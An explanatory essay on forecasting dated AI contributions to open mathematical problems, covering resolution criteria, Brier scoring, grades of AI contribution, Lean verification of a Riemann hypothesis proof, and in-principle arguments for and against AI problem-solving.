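# From "AI could solve it" to "AI will solve it by this date": forecasting AI contributions to hard open problems

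## What exactly is being forecast?

An open problem is a question that specialists have stated clearly but not yet answered. Mathematics has many, and some of the best known have stood for more than a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to solve them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. People had argued for years over whether an AI could do such a thing and, if so, when.

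"An AI could prove this" is an in-principle argument that some AI, built at some time, could find the solution, so no number of years without a solution would refute it. "An AI will prove this by 2030" can turn out false on the first day of 2031, but only if people agreed beforehand on what was supposed to happen. They would need to settle whether a proof of a special case counts, whether a proof counts if a person had the main idea and the AI filled in the rest, and who decides whether the proof is right. "Will" is also too strong for anyone who is not certain. A dated forecast therefore gives a probability that a defined event happens by a given date.

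### Probabilities for several dates

A single date leaves a lot out, and forecasters often give probabilities for several. Suppose someone puts the chance that an AI solves a certain problem at 5% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 (the numbers are invented). These are points on a cumulative probability curve. If T is the date of the solution, the curve's height at date t is P(T ≤ t), the probability that the AI has solved the problem by then. The curve never falls, because a problem solved by 2030 is still solved in 2040. Subtracting one point from a later one gives the probability for the years between them, so the chance of a solution from 2028 to 2030 is 30% minus 5%, or 25%. The remaining 40% covers both a solution after 2040 and no solution ever.

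The same arithmetic shows how to update a forecast when no solution appears. If the problem is still open at the end of 2027, the forecaster removes the 5% chance of a solution by then and rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The chance of a solution by the end of 2030 then falls from 30% to 25/95, or about 26%. A larger change would require evidence beyond the fact that the problem is still open.

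The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome rewards people for stating what they believe. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 30%, a forecaster who says 30% has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 10% has an expected score of 0.25. That difference of 0.04 is small compared with the effect of the outcome, since the 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. One solved problem therefore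 tells us little about who forecasts well, and we need many scored questions to find out.

### Resolution criteria

Someone must decide whether the event happened before a forecast can be scored. The written rules for that decision are the resolution criteria, and in mathematics they are harder to write than they look. For example, in July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps have an inverse. The counterexample, found with Claude, is in three dimensions and disproves the conjecture in every dimension from three up. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) adds that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. Two people who had bet on "AI settles the Jacobian conjecture" could therefore disagree about whether it had happened.

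Partial results cause similar trouble. In August 2026 Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis when asked, but produced a different new result along the way, which Anthropic then published with a computer-checkable proof. That result counts for nothing if the criterion is "proves the hypothesis", but it might count for a lot if the criterion is "makes significant progress", depending on who is judging.

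The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions from experts, asked a panel whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI's help would count as substantial if five mathematicians in the relevant field agreed that its part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". In an FRI interview, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), still found the phrase highly subjective. He left a margin in his forecasts for judges who might read it more liberally. He also warned that if a question is too loosely worded, each forecaster may end up answering a different one.

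### Grades of contribution

"AI solved it" can describe very different amounts of work, so it helps to separate five grades. The examples for all but the first are in Liu's history of the field.

1. The AI finds an existing answer in the literature which the people asking did not know about.
2. The AI suggests an idea and people turn it into a proof. In 2021 Davies and colleagues examined what trained neural networks were relying on, and this guided mathematicians to a new theorem about knots. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay from July 2026, has a good name for an AI in this role: an "intuition pump".
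3. The AI proves a lemma, a smaller result that people need as a step in a larger argument. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their own current research as a test called First Proof. Expert reviewers judged an internal model from the company OpenAI to have solved about five. A majority of assessors accepted six solutions from Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind.
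4. The AI solves the problem with human direction. The Riemann proof belongs here. By Alpöge's own account, in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.
5. The AI solves the problem alone. Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, also in February 2026.

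FRI's standard of substantial assistance does not set a clear cutoff between two of these grades. A literature find fails because the answer is not original. A suggested idea could pass if the whole proof depended on it, while a routine lemma could fail even though the AI did more of the writing. A forecaster has to determine which grade the criteria require, because AI can reach a low grade years before a high one.

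The line between directed and solitary work is the hardest to draw. When the mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had solved an open problem with no human input, he labelled every paragraph of the resulting paper as human or AI and linked to the prompts. Yet The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* points out that people still write the prompt and select and correct the output. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a sceptic who can go on crediting every joint discovery to humans using AI as a tool. No experiment will settle that dispute, but a resolution rule can avoid it by listing what people may do. For example, the rule could allow them to choose the problem but not to propose a method.

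*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) instead grades how humans and AI divide the work. Its levels run from no AI, through an AI collaborator whose every output a human reviews, to an agent that runs its own experiments under a research plan while a human steers and audits. This scale is easier to apply because the logs record who did what. But it does not measure how much the AI's work mattered, since an autonomous agent can work for a week without producing anything of interest.

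### The Erdős posts of October 2025

The lowest grade is easy to mistake for the highest. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists with their status on a website. The first claims about GPT-5 and these problems were defensibly worded. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 was superhuman at literature search. He wrote that it had "solved" Erdős problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke then followed up with ten problems that were "listed as open", plus partial progress on eleven others.

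Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote in a since-deleted post that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems" (quoted in Olson (2025), *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*). Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally does not know of a paper with a solution (Slashdot, *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math*, 2025). GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The OpenAI researchers admitted the mistake, and The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

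The search was good work. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the researchers gave the model a link to or screenshot of every problem listed as open and told it to look online for a solution anyway. The site's numbering dates only from 2024, so a search for "problem 339" would not have found an older paper, and the model had to recognise the mathematics. But anyone counting newly solved problems that weekend who took Weil's post at face value would have wrongly added ten to the total.

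Liu notes that in January 2026 an AI proof of another Erdős problem turned out to answer a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A criterion can guard against this by requiring, in addition to a correct proof, that no earlier solution exists, and by naming who will search for one.

### Checking a proof in Lean

Mathematicians used to rely on other mathematicians to check their proofs by reading them. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, which is faster. The author writes the definitions, theorem and proof as code, and can build on definitions and standard results from a shared library called Mathlib. A small program called the kernel then checks each step, so readers have to trust the kernel but not the author, who may be a machine.

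*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, lists three things the kernel does not cover. An author can add an axiom, and so assume something that needed proof. An author can also leave a gap behind the placeholder word "sorry", or use shortcuts that hand part of the checking to other software. Finally, the theorem in the code may not be the theorem in the title. Software can flag the extra axioms and the gaps, but comparing the code with the conjecture takes a person who understands both.

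The Riemann proof shows how people deal with these weak points. It came out on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks. First, the statement was the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Second, dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly Mathlib's version. Fourth, several proof checkers written by different people accepted the exported proof. As for hidden assumptions, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

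### Discovery dates and resolution dates

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November, so six days passed before certification. That delay would barely affect a forecast that resolves on a Lean check, but waiting for official recognition could make a larger difference.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute set up the Millennium Prizes in 2000. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, in force since September 2018, requires a solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, normally a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must win general acceptance among mathematicians, before the institute decides whether to appoint a committee of at least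 three people to examine it. Only the institute may interpret the rules, and it may change them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded one prize so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, a question from 1904 about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Grigoriy Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003, and the institute announced the award on 18 March 2010, about seven years after he had finished (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2010). Much of the delay came from checking the proof. Perelman had published something close to a sketch, and dozens of mathematicians spent several years filling in and verifying the details, as Science News' *Million-dollar math prize awarded, but not necessarily accepted* describes. The 2018 rules, which require a wait of at least two years, came later, so the Poincaré case is a weak guide to how long the institute takes under them.

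Lean can cut the checking from years to a day, but it does not remove the rest of the wait. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement historic and defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. It is waiting for "rigorous human understanding". The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, citing the BBC, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided about the prize. No journal had published a full human-readable account by early December 2026, so the institute cannot award the prize before December 2028 unless it changes its rules.

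Mayland noticed the two-year wait while working on FRI's question, so he put his forecast for 2027 close to zero, regardless of what he thought of the AI. The choice of criterion can affect a score just as much. Suppose someone gave a 10% chance that AI would help to settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The forecast scores 0.81 if the criterion was a proof that passes Lean, because that happened, and 0.01 if it was recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which will not have happened by then.

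## What shows that AI could solve a problem in principle?

Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, so it no longer needs an in-principle argument. For problems that are still open, people have to argue more generally, some from the human brain and others from the laws of physics or the fact that computers can check proofs.

### Brains as physical systems

People solve open problems with their brains, and brains are physical objects. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this thought into what he calls the emulation argument:

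1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.
4. So there will be AI of at least human level, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops us from using that capacity.

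Chalmers adds "before long", which he defines as within centuries, to the second premise and the conclusion. Without those words, and with "could" in place of "will", the argument would only be about what is possible in principle.

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence too, and faster. He grants that a critic could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

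Critics have attacked each premise of the emulation argument. John Lucas and Roger Penrose held that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Chalmers replies that even on Penrose's view the brain works mechanically, through quantum processes that no algorithm captures, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. John Searle objected that an emulated brain might behave like a person without having a mind. This objection matters little here, because a proof that Lean accepts is valid whether or not its author understood it. The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps to run the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

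Even if every premise is true, the argument does not by itself show that AI could solve any particular open problem. An emulated mathematician could do what a mathematician can do, but mathematicians have not solved the problem. Emulations could run faster than brains and in large numbers, so they could supply a million years of ordinary mathematical work if that would be enough. But someone who uses the argument has to add the premise that some amount of such work would be enough.

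Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dispute the second premise. They consider its strongest version, which rests on physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over time according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of its parts. If the brain is such a system, a universal quantum computer could simulate it as precisely as we like.

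Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture. Even if it is true, to simulate a brain someone would have to write down H and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with. They argue that nobody can obtain all this, though they do not deny that a computer could run the simulation if it had it. This is an objection to building an AI by copying a brain, and it does not rule out other ways of building one.

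Landgrebe and Smith have a broader argument against the other routes, based on what they call non-ergodicity. In a non-ergodic process, an average over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens in one case over time. Their example, borrowed from economics, is a gamble that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth of many gamblers grows by 5% a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. Landgrebe and Smith think that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so a model trained on past data is not guaranteed to work on new data.

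This worry is fair for conversation or markets, but the rules of proof don't change from day to day. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on sequences of text that are absent from their training material, but mathematics already has a counterexample. The Erdős unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI announced an AI disproof of it in 2026. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* reports a later test of a model that OpenAI had trained before any public disproof existed and released nearly a month before the announcement. With web search turned off, the model produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials.

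### What physical law allows

Deutsch has a more general argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to the extracts in *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he holds that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". Applied to an open problem, the argument runs:

1. Whatever the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge.
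2. No law of nature forbids a machine from writing down a solution to this problem.
3. So a machine could write one down, given the right knowledge.

Unlike the argument from the brain, this one does not depend on what people can do. But it depends heavily on its final condition, that we have the necessary knowledge. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* notes that the claim looks like a tautology, since it amounts to saying that we can solve a problem if we know how. It reads Deutsch as claiming that lack of knowledge is the only barrier, without guaranteeing that anyone will overcome it. For an open problem in mathematics, the missing knowledge is more or less the solution.

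The second premise also needs more support than it usually gets. No machine can prove a false conjecture, for reasons of logic rather than physics. Deutsch's dichotomy also covers transformations "in a given time with given resources", so "solve this within five years on existing computers" is either forbidden or achievable too, and we can't tell which from the dichotomy.

### Listing every proof

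For mathematics there is an argument that needs neither brains nor physics.

1. A proof in a formal system such as Lean is a finite string of symbols.
2. A computer can check whether a given string is a correct proof of a given statement.
3. A program can list all finite strings, shortest first, and will reach each one eventually.
4. So if the statement has a proof, a program that lists and checks strings will find it.

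This is the most secure of the three arguments. A programmer could write the program in an afternoon, but it would take far too long to run. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^1000, or about 10^1699, strings of 1,000 symbols, which is about half a page. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a computer making 10^18 checks a second since the beginning would have made about 4 × 10^35. That is enough to check every string of up to 20 symbols and most of those with 21. A computer a million times faster would have finished the strings of 24 symbols. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines.

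AI systems can find proofs without checking most of the possible strings. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. A neural network with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) takes in the current state of an unfinished proof, suggests promising next steps and estimates how well the attempt is likely to go. The search then concentrates on the better branches. GPT-5.5 Pro needed an average of about 107,000 tokens, or chunks of text, for each of its unit distance disproofs. With that many tokens, a blind search would still have been trying strings a few words long. The listing argument therefore gives no useful estimate of how hard a problem is for an AI that has learned which steps to try.

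### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin found a much cleverer way of trying everything. Levin later recalled that it grew out of his excitement about Andrey Kolmogorov's work on measuring information by the length of programs. His method lists programs that might produce a solution, instead of listing solutions. It works for any problem where a computer can check an answer, and one standard version goes like this:

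1. Write all possible programs in binary, in a format where no program is the beginning of another. Call a program's length in bits ℓ.
2. Set a time budget of t steps, starting with t = 1.
3. Run each program with ℓ no greater than log₂ t for t × 2^(−ℓ) steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share, and the format ensures that the shares add up to no more than t.
4. Check every output, and stop if one is a correct solution.
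5. Otherwise double t and go back to step 3.

Suppose the best program for the job has length ℓ and takes t* steps, including the check. The search succeeds as soon as the budget reaches 2^ℓ × t* steps. Since the budget doubles each round, the last round takes less than twice that many steps. All the rounds together take less than twice as many steps as the last one, so the total is below 4 × 2^ℓ × t*.

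The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program, not on the size of the task. The blog post *the best algorithm ever* (2023) illustrates this with factoring whole numbers. If some program factors n-digit numbers in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, then so does Levin's search, even though nobody has given it a factoring method. The search is slower by a constant factor, which computer scientists usually ignore when they compare how running times grow. *levins great discoveries* (2011) gives the full theorem, which also allows for a small added term, and reports that Levin published it without a proof. Vladimir Sazonov later worked one out.

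The constant makes the method unusable in practice. A program of 20 characters, at 8 bits each, has 160 bits, so its constant is 2^160, or about 10^48. At 10^18 steps a second, the search would take more than 10^30 seconds to reach that program, even if the program itself finished in a single step. Programs that prove hard theorems are longer than that. AlphaProof's network would take up 3 billion bits at only one bit per parameter, which makes the constant a number with about 900 million digits. A shorter program might do the same job, but it would have to be shorter than 20 characters to help.

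Researchers have tried to speed up universal search. In 2010 Luca Trevisan studied whether the exponential dependence on program length could become polynomial, according to ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*. The *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reused solutions to earlier tasks and made universal search 1,000 times faster in its experiments, which offsets only about ten bits of program length.

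Levin's theorem is of little help with an open problem for another reason. "Optimal up to a constant factor" describes how running time grows as tasks get larger, but the Riemann hypothesis is a single task of fixed size. For a single task, one of the programs on Levin's list just prints the answer, and the constant factor can account for all of the difficulty.

### Questions that no proof settles

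The listing argument applies only to statements that have a proof, and some have none. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements with neither a proof nor a disproof. The best-known example from ordinary mathematics is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the possible sizes of infinite sets. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot settle it. A program looking for a proof or a disproof from those axioms would run forever, and nobody could tell from the wait alone that it would never stop.

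Mathematicians did show that the continuum hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms, and an AI could in principle have proved this too. The resolution criteria determine whether such a result counts as solving the problem.

Gödel's theorem limits what a given set of axioms can prove, but both people and computers can switch to stronger axioms. The theorem therefore doesn't show that machines are more limited than mathematicians, though some people take it that way. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* argues that computers cannot construct a proof of Kruskal's tree theorem, a result about infinite sequences of branching diagrams, because the proof goes beyond the logic they run on. But the same paper accepts that a computer can check such a proof in set theory, so the listing program can find it, however slowly.

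Other questions, such as what dark matter is made of, can't be answered by proof from axioms. A program that listed every string would eventually print the correct theory, but only observations could distinguish it from the wrong ones. The argument from the brain also applies to such questions, since human scientists answer them, but an AI would need instruments and data, just as those scientists do.

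### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

The arguments so far concern whether a capable program exists. Someone still has to find it, which today mostly means training a neural network on data. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts well-known objections to language models by the kind of limit they claim. A surprisingly large number concern learnability. They claim that a good enough program may exist, but that training a model on any feasible amount of data would not find it.

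The most ambitious version comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The paper accepts that human thinking may be a form of computation, so it does not dispute the in-principle argument. It quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and sets out to prove that learning to think like a human is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow so fast as situations become more complex that no realistic amount would be enough.

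They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and any learning method she likes. She can draw samples from a distribution D of situations and human responses. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. She does not have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must not be negligible.

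The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which you see samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels. You know that either some small, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip, and you have to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could feed it the samples, run it several times and test each resulting program on fresh samples. If the best one beat chance, you would answer that a perfect program exists. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so her fast method cannot exist.

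Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that fail to match human behaviour even approximately. They extend this conclusion to individual abilities such as reasoning and problem-solving.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on arbitrary data. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

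Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out learning tasks that AI can already do. Every step still works if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs years ago. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. The proof does establish that some distributions are too hard to learn, but computer scientists already knew that.

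Older hardness results have the same limitation. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any setting of a network's weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, and so probably intractable in the worst case, even for a network with two hidden units. People now train networks with billions of weights. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that a worst-case theorem does not make every practical case hard. It also notes that the existence of good weights is no reason to expect training to find them.

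Anyone trying to repair the proof would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They could instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, such as the output of people computing a cryptographic function by hand, but Guerzhoy thinks they would then have to explain why failing to learn that part matters. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) notes that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task, so a method can only be good at some structured set of tasks. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, described her theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but real learning methods do make such assumptions, and some suit their tasks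 very well.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy returns to evolution with another argument. He argues that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either the Earth was exponentially lucky to produce them or P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, and the intractability arguments assume it or something close to it. This challenges the view that human-level language is intractable by any route. It has less force against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from examples of human behaviour, and evolution had no such examples.

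Guerzhoy's objection to the proof looks correct, but as he says himself, it does not show that human-like thinking is learnable.

This dispute matters less for a particular open problem, such as whether P equals NP, than either side's conclusion suggests. If van Rooij and colleagues are right, no AI trained on human data will soon respond as people do across the full range of situations. But a system could differ from humans in countless situations and still write a correct proof that P ≠ NP, so the theorem would not rule out an AI proof. If Guerzhoy is right, one supposed barrier is gone, but that gives no reason to think that a proof exists or that any AI would find it.

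AlphaProof's training also differs from Dr. Ingenia's task. AlphaProof learned by reinforcement, with Lean checking its attempts, so it was rewarded for correct proofs whether or not a human would have written them.

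## Why does possibility say so little about dates?

Suppose an argument completely convinces a forecaster that an AI could solve some open problem. She can use a short calculation to work out how much to change her existing forecast for 2030.

### The same factor for every date

Let S be the statement that an AI could solve the problem, at some time and at some cost, and let T be the date when one does. If an AI has solved the problem by date t, then S is true. So "T ≤ t and S" is the same event as "T ≤ t", and the definition of conditional probability gives

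P(T ≤ t | S) = P(T ≤ t and S) / P(S) = P(T ≤ t) / P(S).

Because P(S) does not depend on t, learning that S is true multiplies the probability of every date by the same number, 1/P(S), so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same.

Suppose the forecaster began with P(S) = 0.8 and gave a solution a 10% chance by 2030, 20% by 2035 and 40% by 2050 (the numbers are invented). Once she is certain of S, these become 12.5%, 25% and 50%. She still thinks a solution by 2050 is four times as likely as one by 2030. Her curve now reaches 50% earlier, in 2050, but only because every probability on it has been multiplied by 1.25.

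Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) give the example of a missing letter in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. Your assistant has an 80% chance of having put it in your desk, which has eight equally likely drawers, so each drawer has a 10% chance of containing it. If he then remembers for certain that he put it in the desk, each drawer's chance rises to 12.5%, but the drawers are still equally likely, so you still don't know which one to open first.

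Few arguments deserve complete confidence. If an argument raises P(S) only from 0.8 to 0.9 and contains nothing about timing, the chance of a solution by 2030 rises from 10% to 11.25%.

The result is very different for someone who starts with P(S) = 0.2. If she also gives 10% to a solution by 2030, becoming certain of S raises that to 50%. Her starting position is consistent but odd, because she thinks an AI probably can't solve the problem, but that if it can, there is an even chance of a solution by 2030. In-principle arguments matter a great deal to people like her, and they also matter to thorough sceptics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. For a clearly stated problem in mathematics, most forecasters would put P(S) much closer to 1, so becoming certain of S would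 hardly change their forecast for 2030.

A long run of failure can lower P(S). In the desk problem, after you have found seven drawers empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to one in three. If your assistant then remembered that the letter was in the desk, the chance that it is in the last drawer would rise from one in three to certainty. So an in-principle argument is more informative after a fruitless search than before it. But because an open problem has no last possible date, such an argument can't make a solution by any particular date certain in the same way.

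Arguments for impossibility do not share this weakness. If S is false, the probability of every date is zero.

### Methods, costs and minimum times

Most real arguments contain more than the bare claim S. If E is everything in the argument, then

P(T ≤ t | E) = P(S | E) × P(T ≤ t | S, E).

A pure in-principle argument changes only P(S | E). To change the relative chances of different dates, an argument has to affect the other factor, which is about timing. In Falk and colleagues' companion problem, a tourist arrives at 11:30 p.m. at a bus stop with no timetable. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running, in which case the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. Each interval therefore has a 10% chance. If a passer-by tells him that the route is running, each interval's chance rises to about 17%. A timetable showing a bus at 11:52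 would put nearly all of the probability on one interval.

A proof that an algorithm exists often doesn't show when it will be useful, or whether it ever will. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow ever to use. There is already a more limited result of this kind. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a new algorithm for 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026). With 1,000 variables, and ignoring constants, that is about 10^165 steps, which gives no basis for predicting when practical solvers will get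 faster. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the technique practical solvers already use.

Dates are easier to estimate when people know how much computing a method needs. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems that month. The model solved about 10% of them, using about three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's Pro models for each solution. If you know that someone will make such an attempt on a similar problem next month, you can start with a roughly 10% chance that it will be solved then. Arguments from brains or physics could not have given you that estimate. It doesn't apply to every problem, however. P ≠ NP was missing from the list of solutions, "surely not for lack of trying" in Aaronson's view.

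Cost estimates can also show what still has to improve. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised a conference on machine translation ten years earlier, warned newspaper readers in *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962) not to be fooled by demonstrations of computers translating Russian science. By his rough figures, translating a page cost £2 whether a human or a machine did it. A hundred scientists would then read the page, each taking six minutes over the human version and at least twelve over the machine's. With their time at £1 an hour, the total cost was £12 for the human version and at least £22 for the machine's.

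Bar-Hillel added that halving the machine's price would make little difference, and his figures support this. At £1 a page, machine translation would save money only if readers needed less than 6.6 minutes. Unlike the claim that "a machine could translate", this threshold gives a forecaster something to measure every year.

A minimum time rules out early dates. If the answer depends on a ten-year experiment that nobody has started, the chance of an answer within nine years is zero even if P(S) is 1. The Clay Mathematics Institute's two-year wait likewise rules out early dates for official recognition. Neither minimum helps to estimate how long after the earliest possible date the event will come.

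### From a first success to the finish

People often treat a first success as a sign that the rest will follow soon. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated machine translation. The press noted how small the experiment was, but also printed a forecast by Georgetown's Leon Dostert that machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three, years" (Hutchins, 2004).

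Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959) explained why early progress looked better than it was. A twenty-word Russian sentence in which each word has two possible English renderings has 2^20, or about a million, possible translations. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3^4, or 81, translations remain, so more than 99.99% of the work seems to be done. But four words are still unsettled, and they may be the hard ones.

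Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80 per cent fallacy" for this mistake. If effort were proportional to progress, the last 20% would take a quarter of the effort of the first 80%. He expected it to take many times as much, and a few per cent to remain impossible.

Dreyfus credits Bar-Hillel with the broader name, the "first step fallacy". First-step thinking, Dreyfus writes, "has the idea of a successful last step built in", but a successful first step does not guarantee a successful last one. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. When the AI pioneer John McCarthy presented a programme for giving computers common sense, Bar-Hillel replied that he was not persuaded that even the first step had been taken. His comment is reprinted in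 *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012).

In the 1970s Michael Sipser, then a graduate student, bet an ounce of gold that someone would settle P versus NP by the end of the century. In the 1980s he solved a version of the problem for a restricted kind of computation, and several other results also raised hopes that a full solution was near. He lost the bet and paid, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021).

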